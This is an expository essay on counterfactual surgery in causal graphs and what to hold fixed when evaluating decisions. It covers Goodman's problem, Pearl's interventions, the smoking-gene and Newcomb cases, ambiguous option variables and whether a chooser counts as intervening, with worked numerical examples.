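# Counterfactual surgery on causal graphs: what to hold fixed when evaluating alternative decisions

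## Causal graphs, surgery and the value of an option

To judge an option before taking it, an agent asks what would happen if she took it. Decision theory studies how to answer that question and how to choose based on the answers. One common method represents the situation as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, and treats the option as surgery on the graph. The agent sets one variable by hand, cuts it off from its usual causes, and works out the rest. The idea goes back to econometricians of the 1940s. From the 1990s on, philosophers and computer scientists, most notably Judea Pearl, turned it into a general theory of causal reasoning.

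The method gives exact answers once someone has chosen which variable to set, which evidence to keep and which other facts to hold fixed. The graph does not determine these choices, so two people can agree on every arrow and probability and still rank the same options in opposite orders.

### Goodman's problem

This problem is older than causal graphs. A counterfactual supposition changes one fact and leaves open which others stay the same. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947), where he considered a match that nobody has scratched. If the match is dry and well made, and the air is ordinary, it seems true that it would have lit if someone had scratched it. But scratching alone does not entail a flame. The inference also needs further facts (the match is dry, there is oxygen) and a law that connects them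 to lighting. Goodman asked which further facts a person may use. She cannot use every truth, because one truth is that nobody scratched the match, and that contradicts the supposition.

An obvious repair is to admit any truth compatible with the supposition, but this can lead to conflicting conclusions, as Chateaubriand (2011) explains in *Goodman and Parry on Counterfactuals*. Suppose that Jones is in neither of the two Carolinas. If we hold fixed the fact that he is not in South Carolina, we conclude that he would be in North Carolina if he were in Carolina. If we instead hold fixed the fact that he is not in North Carolina, we conclude that he would be in South Carolina. Each fact is true and compatible with his being in Carolina, but the conclusions conflict because he could not be in both states at once.

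Goodman next tried a consistency clause, which rejects a counterfactual whenever some other admissible fact supports the opposite conclusion. This also fails for the match, which was dry and did not light. If we hold its dryness fixed, we conclude that it would have lit if scratched, but if we instead hold fixed that it did not light, the same law lets us conclude that it would not have been dry if scratched. Nearly everyone keeps the dryness. The natural reason is that the match would have lit if scratched, so we cannot use its not lighting as a premise, but this reason is the counterfactual in question. Goodman called the property he needed cotenability: a fact is cotenable with a supposition if it is not the case that the fact would be false were the supposition true. Defining counterfactuals in terms of cotenability is therefore circular, because cotenability is itself defined by a counterfactual.

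The logician W. T. Parry replied in 1957 that anyone who begins "if Jones were in Carolina" sets aside Jones's actual location "while leaving other things, as far as possible, the same", so nothing about where Jones now is may serve as background. Goodman answered that this rule covers only suppositions about location and that "about" is too vague for the rule to depend on. Parry's formal version of the rule also failed, because if Jones is in fact in South Dakota, a premise such as "Jones is in a state whose name contains the word 'South'" indirectly reintroduces his location. Chateaubriand nevertheless thinks that Parry had the right idea, and that the task is to say what separates legitimate background facts from illegitimate ones.

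### Graphs, structural equations and surgery

Causal graphs draw that line by the direction of the arrows. A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows from direct cause to effect, with no cycles. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the standard definition of the model behind such a graph. The model contains background variables, whose values come from outside it; the variables that it sets out to explain; one structural equation for each explained variable; and a probability distribution over the background variables. A structural equation is a rule that gives a variable's value from its direct causes, known as its parents, and an unmodelled background term:

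vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the variable's value, paᵢ the values of its parents and uᵢ the background term. A structural equation runs only from the causes on the right to the effect on the left, whereas one can solve an ordinary equation for any of its terms.

Surgery, or intervention, sets a variable to a value, deletes the arrows into it, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In the equations, this means replacing the variable's rule with a constant. Surgery that sets X to x is written do(X = x).

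In Goodman's case the rule for the flame is

Lit ← Struck and Dry and Oxygen

and do(Struck = yes) replaces whatever rule governed the striking. Dryness and oxygen are not effects of striking, so they keep their values. The flame is an effect of striking, so its old value goes and the rule supplies a new one. The argument that the match would have been wet needed the fact that it did not light, and surgery discards that fact because it lies downstream of the change.

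Whether this escapes Goodman's circle depends on how one reads the equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* reports that Pearl, and likewise Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, treat them as the basic mechanisms or laws of a system. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward read them as primitive counterfactuals. On their reading, the model derives complicated counterfactuals from simple ones that are assumed, so the circle remains. On the mechanism reading, the model assumes causation instead. Neither reading explains counterfactuals in wholly different terms. This limitation need not trouble a person deciding whether to strike a match, since she usually knows how matches work.

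Surgery and ordinary judgement can also give different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes a person who is determined to prevent a fire and will strike a match only if it is wet. It seems false that the match would have lit if it had been struck. Surgery on the striking gives the opposite answer, because it deletes the arrow from the state of the match to the striking and keeps the match dry, so the match lights. To recover the ordinary answer, one has to let the supposition change something that happened before the striking, which makes it a backtracking counterfactual.

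### Seeing a value and setting it

Conditioning means revising all probabilities after learning a variable's value, including the probabilities of its causes. The conditional probability P(B | A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to contrast conditioning with surgery. Someone rolls the dice out of sight and announces only their sum and their difference. The difference is zero with probability 1/6. If the announced sum is 2, a listener knows that both dice show one, so the difference must be zero. But if the announcer reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, her report doesn't depend on the dice, and the probability of a zero difference stays at 1/6. In symbols, P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) is 1, while P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) is 1/6.

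The general rule for surgery follows from a property known as the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, each variable is probabilistically independent of everything that is not among its effects. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, notes that the condition holds in any acyclic model whose background terms are independent of one another. The probability of a complete assignment of values is then a product with one factor for each variable:

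P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Surgery on X removes the factor for X and keeps the others. The result is the truncated factorisation:

If the assignment v₁, …, vₙ gives X the value x, then P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), where the product is taken over every variable except X. Otherwise, the probability is 0.

To set several variables at once, one removes a factor for each. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl writes the rule for a single variable as the old probability of the assignment divided by P(x | z), where z stands for the values of the variables that the act does not affect. He points out that this needs only the old probabilities and the shape of the graph, so a person can predict the effect of a simple intervention without knowing the equations.

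The Markov condition explains why some correlations vanish once one learns a third fact. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and brings a storm. A falling barometer is therefore good evidence of a storm, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer, because the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. Forcing the barometer's needle up does not change the weather. Pearl uses this example to argue against judging acts by conditional probabilities, since people who did so would tamper with barometers to keep storms away.

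Conditioning on a collider, which is a common effect of two variables, can also make its independent causes correlated. In an invented example, a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and each fault independently has a 10% chance. When the car fails to start, the probability of a flat battery rises to about 53%. If the driver then finds the tank empty, it drops back to 10%, because the empty tank already accounts for the failure. Holding on to an extra piece of evidence can therefore do harm, because it may make things correlated that have no influence on each other.

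In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a drug looks beneficial when we see who takes it but lowers survival when we set everyone to take it. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and most of them do. Doctors usually give the drug to patients with hypertension and not to the rest. The drug saves resistant patients and kills the others. Of the patients who took it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if a health official gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The observed survival rate is higher with the drug because doctors give it mostly to the patients it helps. Surgery removes this effect by cutting the arrow from hypertension to treatment.

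### Two ways to value an option

An agent who maximises expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Pearl writes this as

EU(x) = Σ Pₓ(y) U(y)

where U(y) is the utility of outcome y and Pₓ(y) is the probability that y would come about if the agent did x. The dispute is over what to put in for Pₓ(y). Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should judge options by the outcomes she would expect on learning that she takes them, so it uses P(y | x). Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that she should judge options by what they would bring about. On a causal graph its natural expression is P(y | do(x)), although philosophers have also formulated CDT without graphs.

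The standard test case is the smoking gene. Suppose, contrary to medical fact, that smoking has no effect on cancer. A gene makes people inclined to smoke and separately makes them prone to cancer. The following numbers are invented. One person in five carries the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8, and others 0.2. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.5, and others 0.05. An agent who does not know whether she carries the gene values smoking at +10 and cancer at −100.

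In a population of 1,000, 160 of the 200 carriers smoke, as do 160 of the 800 non-carriers. Half of all smokers are carriers, compared with about 6% of abstainers, so the cancer rates are 27.5% for smokers and 7.6% for abstainers. An agent who conditions on her own act treats herself as a random member of the group that matches her choice. Surgery keeps her probability of carrying the gene at 20%, so her cancer risk is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14% whether or not she smokes.

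| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer, by conditioning | 27.5% | 7.6% |
| Expected value, by conditioning | −17.5 | −7.6 |
| Chance of cancer, by surgery | 14% | 14% |
| Expected value, by surgery | −4 | −14 |

Conditioning favours abstaining by about ten points, and surgery favours smoking by exactly ten, which is the value of smoking itself.

Conditioning and surgery can be seen as different ways of moving probability away from the possibilities in which the agent abstains. Pearl explains that conditioning spreads this probability over all the remaining possibilities, in proportion to what each already had. Smoking carriers and smoking non-carriers start with 160 each, so they end up equal. Surgery keeps the probability within each history. The 40 abstaining carriers become smoking carriers and the 640 abstaining non-carriers become smoking non-carriers, which preserves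 the ratio of 200 to 800. David Lewis had described this general kind of transfer, which he called imaging, in which each excluded possibility passes its probability to those most similar to it. Pearl shows that surgery is a form of imaging, provided that possibilities with the same past count as equally similar and that ties divide in proportion to prior probability. The first condition is a substantial assumption, and it answers Goodman's question by holding the whole past fixed.

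Most people who consider the smoking case favor surgery, because an agent who abstains doesn't change her genes and gives up a pleasure just to get favorable evidence about them. Pearl makes the same objection using the example of patients who would avoid the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill.

A defender of EDT can reply that the agent has conditioned on too little. Huber distinguishes learning that X = x is true from learning that someone has *made* it true. The second piece of information is stronger. He shows that the probabilities after surgery are conditional probabilities given this fuller evidence, and that for a model with known parents they come to

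Σ P(· | x, pa) P(pa)

On this approach, the agent conditions on the act separately for each setting of its causes, then averages the results using the original probabilities of those causes. In the smoking case, this gives 14% again. Huber concludes that at least one version of CDT is a form of EDT that takes account of all the evidence, and he repeats the claim in a companion note, *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*. The two columns of verdicts still differ, but the disagreement is now over a question of fact about the agent, namely whether she knows that her choice is an intervention from outside or whether the gene influenced it. Huber claims only that her evidence will often include the fact that her choice is an intervention.

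### Counterfactuals about a particular case

Bareinboim and colleagues arrange questions about seeing, doing and imagining in a hierarchy, which they name after Pearl. Conditioning answers questions about seeing, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease. Surgery answers questions about doing, such as whether an aspirin will cure a headache. Questions about imagining need both methods. Whether the aspirin cured yesterday's headache is a question of this kind, because it concerns a case whose outcome is already known.

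Pearl's procedure for these questions has three steps, to which he gave the names abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background terms from the evidence about what actually happened.
2. Set the variable by surgery.
3. Recompute the variables that depend on it, using the updated background terms.

An invented case shows how the steps work. Half of all patients with some illness never recover, 30% recover only if treated, and 20% recover either way. A doctor assigns the treatment at random. A new patient who is treated recovers with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Another patient went untreated and is still ill. This evidence rules out the group that always recovers, so he belongs to one of the other two groups, which are in the proportion 50 to 30. Setting the treatment and recomputing gives a probability of 30/80, or 0.375, that he would have recovered if treated. The surgery is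 the same in both calculations, but the second first uses the patient's outcome to update the probabilities of the background terms, which here determine his group.

An experiment cannot in general supply the figure of 0.375. A large trial of the treatment would show that 50% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recover. The population just described would produce those results, but so would one in which 30% never recover, 50% recover only if treated, and 20% recover only if left untreated. In that second population the same patient would have recovered with probability 50/80, or 0.625, even though every trial would give the same results in both populations. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a more general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. For almost all models, knowing every conditional probability is not enough to determine the effects of interventions, and knowing the effects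 of every intervention is not enough to determine the counterfactuals. The missing knowledge has to come from assumptions about the mechanisms.

Their drug example shows why the extra detail is useful. Forcing the drug on everyone would be disastrous, but one may still ask whether it would have saved the patients who went without it and died. The three steps give such a patient only a 2% chance of surviving with the drug. For patients who went without it and survived, the chance is about 11%. The doctors had therefore withheld the drug mostly from people it would have killed.

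### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem has the same causal structure as the smoking gene case, which few philosophers find hard, but it has divided them since Robert Nozick brought it to their attention in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The day before, a predictor forecast her choice. The predictor is right 99% of the time about people who take only the opaque box, and equally often about people who take both. If the forecast was that she would take only the opaque box, the predictor put $1,000,000 in it. Otherwise, the predictor left it empty. She knows all this, and nobody will change what is in the boxes before she chooses.

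On the graph, something about the agent, such as her character or way of reasoning, causes both her act and the prediction. The prediction determines the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act together determine what she receives. No arrow runs from the act to the contents.

Conditioning on the act makes the act evidence about the prediction:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
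- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Surgery on the act deletes the arrow from the agent's character to her choice. The opaque box keeps whatever probability of being full the agent gave it beforehand. Call that probability p:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more for every value of p, so the recommendation is the same whether the agent is sure that the box is full or sure that it is empty. The evidential calculation does depend on the predictor's accuracy, but it favors taking one box as soon as that accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so a predictor barely better than a coin flip is enough to produce the conflict.

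Those who take both boxes argue that the money is already there or not, and that a friend who could see inside would tell the agent to take both either way. Those who take one box point out that, if many people play, the one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and the two-boxers with $11,000. Causal decision theorists answer that the one-boxers had more money in their boxes to begin with, and that each of them gave up $1,000 by not taking both. Robert Stalnaker, and later Allan Gibbard and William Harper, took the problem to show that rational decision procedures must include causal or counterfactual reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. However, the causal calculation assumes that the act is the right variable to set. Surgery further up the graph, for example on the agent's character, would change the prediction as well as the act.

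### Three senses of "hold fixed"

Arguments over cases like these often turn on what someone has held fixed, and the phrase has three meanings that people easily run together.

*Leaving alone* means that a variable keeps the probabilities it had, because the surgery does not affect it. The gene's probability stays at 20% when the agent sets her smoking, and the opaque box's probability stays at p. The surgery does not fix the gene at a particular value, and the agent may be quite uncertain about it.

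*Clamping* means using surgery to set a variable other than the option. A gene therapy that removed the gene from everyone would clamp it. The agent then evaluates do(smoke) and do(no gene) together, and the truncated factorisation drops a factor for each.

*Keeping as evidence* means conditioning on a variable at its observed value. For example, an agent whose genetic test comes back negative evaluates smoking given that result.

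The table compares the three using the smoking gene and the drug example of Bareinboim and colleagues. For clamping and evidence, the gene is absent in the smoking case and hypertension is present in the drug case.

| | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | −4 | −14 | 25% | 40% |
| Clamping | +5 | −5 | 25% | 40% |
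| Keeping as evidence | +5 | −5 | 100% | 70% |

Clamping the gene and observing it have the same consequences, because the gene has no causes in the graph. Hypertension, however, is caused by the natural resistance, and it has no effect of its own on survival in this model. Observing it therefore reveals that the patient is resistant, which makes the drug the better choice. Inducing it by some other means would reveal nothing about the patient and would not make the drug safer. A doctor who said she was "holding blood pressure fixed" might mean either of these. For the same patient, she should prescribe the drug if she means observing hypertension and withhold it if she means inducing it.

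The surgery changes a variable that lies downstream of the act, so that variable cannot be held fixed. Using it as evidence also requires specifying whether it describes the world before or after the surgery. Bareinboim and colleagues define P(y | do(x), z) so that z describes the world after the surgery. For the patient who went untreated and is still ill, P(recovered | do(treated), still ill) is therefore zero, since nobody both recovers and stays ill. The three-step procedure gives 0.375 because it takes his illness from the world in which he went untreated.

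## Describing the options so that each has one meaning

To perform surgery, an agent has to translate her option into a variable and a value. If the value covers several acts with different outcomes, do(X = x) has no single effect. The choice of variables also affects what people learn about causes. Woodward (2015) points out in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that many methods of causal inference give different conclusions about the same system when researchers describe it with different variables.

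### The cholesterol example

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. They do not know that total cholesterol includes both low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which causes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which prevents it. Low-cholesterol diets differ in the proportions of LDL and HDL they produce, so experiments with these diets give conflicting results.

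Some invented numbers show how this can reverse a decision. Let a patient's risk score be 2 × LDL − HDL, and suppose she is considering a diet that would raise her total cholesterol by two units. If the whole increase is LDL, her score rises by 4. If it is all HDL, her score falls by 2. More generally, if LDL rises by a units and HDL by the remaining 2 − a, the score changes by

2a − (2 − a) = 3a − 2

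The diet is therefore harmful if it adds more than two-thirds of a unit of LDL and beneficial if it adds less. She cannot determine whether it is harmful or beneficial if she knows only that her total will rise by two units.

Spirtes and Scheines use probabilities for their own version:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
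| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In their population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, and the overall rate of heart disease is about 48%. Setting a person's total cholesterol to medium could cut her chance of heart disease to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which combination of HDL and LDL produces that total. Conditioning on a medium total still gives a single rate of about 61%, because 32 of every 44 people with that total have high LDL. But that rate depends on how common the two combinations are in the population, and a doctor who prescribes a drug to raise HDL has no reason to reproduce those proportions.

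Spirtes and Scheines think that one can report both possible results for the effect of a medium total, put probabilities on the ways of producing that total, or admit that one can't tell. They call it misleading to report a single figure, such as 10%, without warning that another method might give a different one. A randomised trial would produce a single figure without that warning, and nothing in its data would show that another drug with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on the heart.

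Whether a variable is ambiguous depends on the outcome of interest. In a second version of the example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and a medium total gives a 30% chance of it whatever mix of cholesterol produces that total. But HDL also causes another disease, with a probability of 90% if HDL is high and 20% if it is low. A patient who cares only about her heart can treat "medium total cholesterol" as one option, but a patient who cares about both diseases cannot. Dong (2022) concludes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that we must always state an intervention relative to an effect of interest. For a decision maker, the relevant effects include everything she values, so she needs a stricter standard than a researcher studying a single disease.

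Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* turns this into a condition on causes. A variable counts as a cause of an outcome only if all or almost all of the ways it can take a given value have the same effect on that outcome. The temperature of a gas meets this condition for pressure, because the differences between molecular arrangements with the same temperature hardly affect the pressure. Total cholesterol fails it in the first version of the example.

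### Variables tied by definition

Dong explains that holding one component fixed while changing the total does not make the total a suitable variable. If LDL stays fixed, the agent can raise the total only by raising HDL, so she is in effect setting HDL rather than the total. She cannot hold both components fixed and still change the total, because the total is their sum.

This problem can be hard to see in a graph. If someone draws causal arrows from LDL and HDL to total cholesterol, surgery on the total deletes those arrows and leaves LDL and HDL unchanged. The patient's total would then differ from the sum of its parts, which is arithmetically impossible. Deleting an ordinary causal arrow, by contrast, describes something that could happen, such as someone pushing up a barometer's needle by hand.

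James Woodward calls the missing condition independent fixability. A set of variables satisfies it if one could set each variable to any of its possible values while setting all the others to any of theirs. The combinations need only be consistent with logic, mathematics, definitions and part-whole relations, even if nobody could produce them in practice. LDL and HDL satisfy the condition, but LDL, HDL and total cholesterol together do not. "Drives to work" and "stays at home" also violate it if they are two separate yes-or-no variables, since nobody can do both. The remedy is to make them two values of one variable.

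The condition also matters in the philosophy of mind. Some philosophers argue that a person's thoughts cannot cause her movements because her brain state is already enough to cause them. Testing this claim would seem to require changing the thought while holding the brain state fixed, but if the brain state settles what she is thinking, that is impossible even in principle. Woodward (2011) argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that the standard arguments for this view rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. An agent who evaluates one of her own decisions should likewise let the decision's physical basis change with it.

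### Negative and disjunctive options

People often describe an option by what it rules out. Suppose, with invented times, that an agent can drive to work in 30 minutes, cycle in 20 or walk in 60. Not driving is faster than driving if she would cycle and slower if she would walk. If she would cycle with probability q, her expected journey without the car takes

20q + 60(1 − q) = 60 − 40q

minutes, which is less than 30 only if q is above 75%.

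Surgery does not determine q, because it replaces a variable's rule with a single value and "cycle or walk" is two values. Pearl notes that without further information one can give only the range between the two results, here 20 to 60 minutes. One could narrow the range by assuming that the old proportions would hold, so that an agent who normally cycles three times as often as she walks would do the same without a car.

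Pearl shows how fragile this assumption is with an example of a town that has three restaurants. After a terrible meal at the first, some visitors wish they had told their taxi driver to take them to either of the others. One driver in ten takes everyone to the third restaurant. The rest take eight out of nine passengers to the first and one to the second. Overall, 80% of passengers end up at the first restaurant and 10% at each of the others, so keeping the overall proportions would send visitors to the second and third equally often. But if each driver keeps to her own habits, nine visitors out of ten would go to the second. If the chance of a good meal is 60% at the first restaurant, 80% at the second and 10% at the third (invented figures), avoiding the first gives a 45% chance of a good meal under the overall proportions and 73% under the drivers' habits, so whether to give the instruction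 depends on which assumption is used.

In *Interventionist Counterfactuals*, Briggs (2012) extends the logic of surgery to suppositions like these. A counterfactual is true only if its conclusion holds after every surgery that would make its supposition true. For "A or B", these are the surgeries that bring about A, B, or both. For "V is not v", they are the surgeries that set V to any other value. It is therefore false that the agent would have arrived within half an hour if she had not driven, because she might have walked. It is also false that she would have taken longer, because she might have cycled.

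Briggs's rule supports an inference that people ordinarily make. In an example from Schwarz's *Unspecific antecedents*, someone remarks on a hot summer day that the match would have been cancelled if it had rained or snowed. A listener infers that rain alone and snow alone would each have led to cancellation. Theories that consider only the possibilities most similar to the actual world do not support this inference, because a world with rain may be more similar to the actual one than a world with snow.

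The rule can also give different verdicts on logically equivalent descriptions of an option. "She drives" is equivalent to "she drives and the road is clear, or she drives and the road is blocked". The rule applies surgery only to the driving under the short description, but also to the road under the long one. If the road is in fact clear, the short description implies that she would arrive on time, but the long one does not.

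The other consequence is that modus ponens, the inference from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B", can fail when B is itself a conditional. Suppose that the heating is on because the thermostat is turned up. Surgery that sets the heating to "on" still disconnects it from the thermostat. So if the heating were on, then the room would stay warm if someone turned the thermostat down. The heating is on, but the room would not stay warm if someone turned the thermostat down. An option such as "keep the heating on" may therefore mean leaving the system alone or overriding the thermostat, and these have different results if someone turns the thermostat down.

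Briggs's account gives the conditions under which a conclusion holds on every way of not driving, but it does not give the probability of each way. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, sees this as a general difficulty for theories based on surgery, because the supposition often contains too little information to fix the intervention. An agent deciding how to get to work can usually avoid the difficulty, since she chooses whether to cycle or walk. She should compare driving, cycling and walking. She needs a value for q only if someone or something else will determine which alternative occurs, as the taxi driver does for the visitors.

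### What an agent can set

Even "cycle" may describe more than the agent can bring about, since she can decide to cycle and then find that she has a flat tyre. Brian Hedden argued in *Options and the Subjective Ought* (2012) that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make at the time. He is asking what a person ought to do given her beliefs and desires, which may differ from what would in fact be best. He holds that she must be able to take each of her options, and that her state of mind must determine what her options are.

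Bodily actions do not meet both requirements. Whether a hiker can wade across a stream depends on the current as well as on her mind. If her options are the actions she can really perform, they may depend on facts she cannot know. If they are the actions she believes she can perform, the best option according to the theory may be impossible. Deciding to wade across seems to avoid both problems, because she can make the decision even if the current then stops her.

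However, outside facts can block decisions too. In a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors a woman's brain and will step in if she is about to make a certain decision. She knows nothing about him, and her state of mind is the same as it would be without him, but she cannot make that decision. Her state of mind therefore does not determine which decisions are open to her. Treating options as decisions makes such failures much rarer in practice, but it does not meet all of Hedden's requirements.

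An invented case shows why the choice matters. A climber on a ledge can leap across a gap or wait for rescue. A clean leap is worth +10, waiting +4 and a fall −50. When she decides to leap, she lands cleanly 80% of the time and falls the other 20%. When she decides to wait, she waits. Surgery on the movement compares a clean leap with waiting and favours the leap by 10 to 4. Surgery on the decision gives leaping a value of

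0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2

and favours waiting. The decision to leap comes out ahead only if she lands cleanly more than 90% of the time. Surgery on the movement misleads her because it deletes the arrow from decision to movement, and the chance of a fall disappears with it.

Moving the surgery back to an intention can create the opposite problem. In Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire will pay a person a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, but she can keep the money without drinking it. Surgery on the intention results in a million dollars, while surgery on the drinking results only in the illness. Kavka argued that she cannot simply form the intention, because she knows that she will have no reason to drink in the afternoon. An agent may therefore be unable to set a variable at will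 even if setting it would benefit her. Proposals to set something further back, such as the output of her decision procedure, also raise the question of whether she can set it.

### A test for each option

Before any surgery, an agent can test a proposed option by thinking of two ways to bring it about. If they lead to outcomes that she values differently, she should split the variable. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly counts a variable as a good choice if its effect is the same however it is implemented in a more detailed model.

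How a decision-maker should split an option with more than one meaning depends on what she controls. If she can choose between the ways it could happen, as with cycling and walking, each becomes a separate option. If she cannot, as with the clean leap and the fall, she should set the earlier variable she does control and give each way a probability. Splitting the option does not help when the difference lies in the circumstances. For example, a drug may relieve one person's headache but not another's, so someone deciding whether to take it needs evidence about herself.

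The same option can be brought about by different means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill whose flame could also be set by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match, whatever the position of the knob. In the model, a low flame produces rare meat whether it comes from gas or kerosene. Someone who will eat the meat would want to treat these as separate options, because the kerosene could taint it.

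No two acts are alike in every detail, so the splitting has to stop somewhere. Dong points out that broad variables are easier to measure, simplify models and reveal patterns that cover many cases, so some variation can be worth tolerating. An agent can stop splitting when the remaining differences could not change which option is best. The patient who wants to know whether the new diet would lower her risk score only needs to know whether the diet adds less than two-thirds of a unit of LDL.

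## Whether a choice cuts the act off from its causes

In Newcomb's problem, surgery on the act removes the link between the agent's character and her choice. But choices usually have causes, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time must be using information about some of them. An agent who evaluates her options by surgery therefore assumes that her choice is cut off from these causes, and she could be wrong.

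### Adding the intervention to the graph

In *Conditioning and Intervening*, Meek and Glymour (1994) make this assumption explicit by representing the intervention as a separate variable, I. It has an arrow into the act, but nothing in the graph causes it. When I is idle, the act depends on its usual causes. Each of its other values forces a particular act, so if I is "one box", the agent takes one box whatever her character is like.

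The only path from I to the prediction runs through the act, where the arrow from I meets the arrow from the agent's character. The act is a collider on that path, so the causal Markov condition implies that I is independent of the prediction. Suppose the opaque box has an even chance of being full. Learning that the agent takes one box raises that chance to 99%, but learning that she *intervenes* to take one box leaves it at 50%. If she conditions on the intervention, the ordinary evidential formula used by EDT gives $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, so it recommends taking both, as CDT does.

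Meek and Glymour conclude that the dispute between the two theories "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". Both sides can maximise conditional expected utility, but they disagree about whether a person who decides is intervening, which is a question about causes. Hitchcock (2016), who extends the proposal to decisions involving crystal balls and time travel, reports the moral that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions. Meek and Glymour do not say whether agents should think of themselves as intervening, but Pearl holds that they always should when they have a real decision to make.

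### Agents who cannot intervene

Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, argues that Pearl is wrong, because some people with real decisions to make know that they cannot intervene. An example is an agent who faces a predictor that cannot be wrong. An intervention would cause her act independently of the prediction, so if she could intervene, the prediction would sometimes be wrong. She therefore knows that she cannot intervene, and that she will leave with $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both. Stern thinks that she should take one box.

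He reaches the same verdict for some fallible predictors. Suppose that each choice has a 95% chance of matching the prediction and that this chance is a basic fact, with no hidden cause behind the errors. Nothing the agent does can change the odds of a match, so conditioning gives the right values, $950,000 for one box and $51,000 for both. The verdict is also the same if the predictor goes wrong only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily, because the agent cannot cause those fluctuations by deliberating.

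One objection is that these people have no decision to make. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that if a person's character already determines what she will do, it is pointless for her to ask what it would be reasonable to do. Stern sides with Michael Dummett, who replied that she still has to make up her mind. On Stern's view, a person has a decision to make as long as she does not know what she will do and believes that she will do whatever she decides. Someone facing the perfect predictor meets both conditions. She would fail the second if she thought that an empty box would stop her from taking only that box.

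Stern's *The Chances of Choices* contains a more careful defence of taking both boxes. The agent can admit that she is probably not intervening, but add that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and that only interventions are genuine choices. She should therefore choose on the assumption that she is intervening. But she is then ignoring a possibility that she may think likely and that makes a large difference to how much she should expect to win.

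### Being unsure whether one intervenes

Many agents will not know which situation they are in. In another of Stern's examples, ten out of 100 players have free will that their past does not determine, and no player knows whether she is one of them. The predictor is always right about the other 90 players and right about half of the ten, so its overall accuracy is 95%. Each player should be 10% confident that she is intervening.

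A simple way to use this kind of confidence is to work out the value of each option by surgery and by conditioning, and then average the results. Let C be the agent's credence that she intervenes. Suppose that the opaque box has an even chance of being full if she does, and that the predictor is 99% accurate about people who do not. The values are then:

- One box: C × $500,000 + (1 − C) × $990,000
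- Both boxes: C × $501,000 + (1 − C) × $11,000

| Credence that she intervenes | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $745,000 | $256,000 |
| 0.9 | $549,000 | $452,000 |
| 0.999 | $500,490 | $500,510 |
| 1 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Taking both boxes gains $1,000 if she intervenes and loses $979,000 if she does not. By this calculation, one box is better unless she is almost certain that she intervenes, with C above 979/980, or about 0.999. The even chance of a full box does not affect this threshold, because it adds the same amount to both options. For a 95% predictor, Stern calculates a threshold of 899/900.

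However, Stern (2019) argues in *Decision and Intervention* that the most natural extension of Meek and Glymour's framework fails. That extension appears to be this average. In a dissertation chapter with the same title, he sets out the formula, calls it hybridized decision theory and rejects it because it overlooks the different ways a person can fail to intervene.

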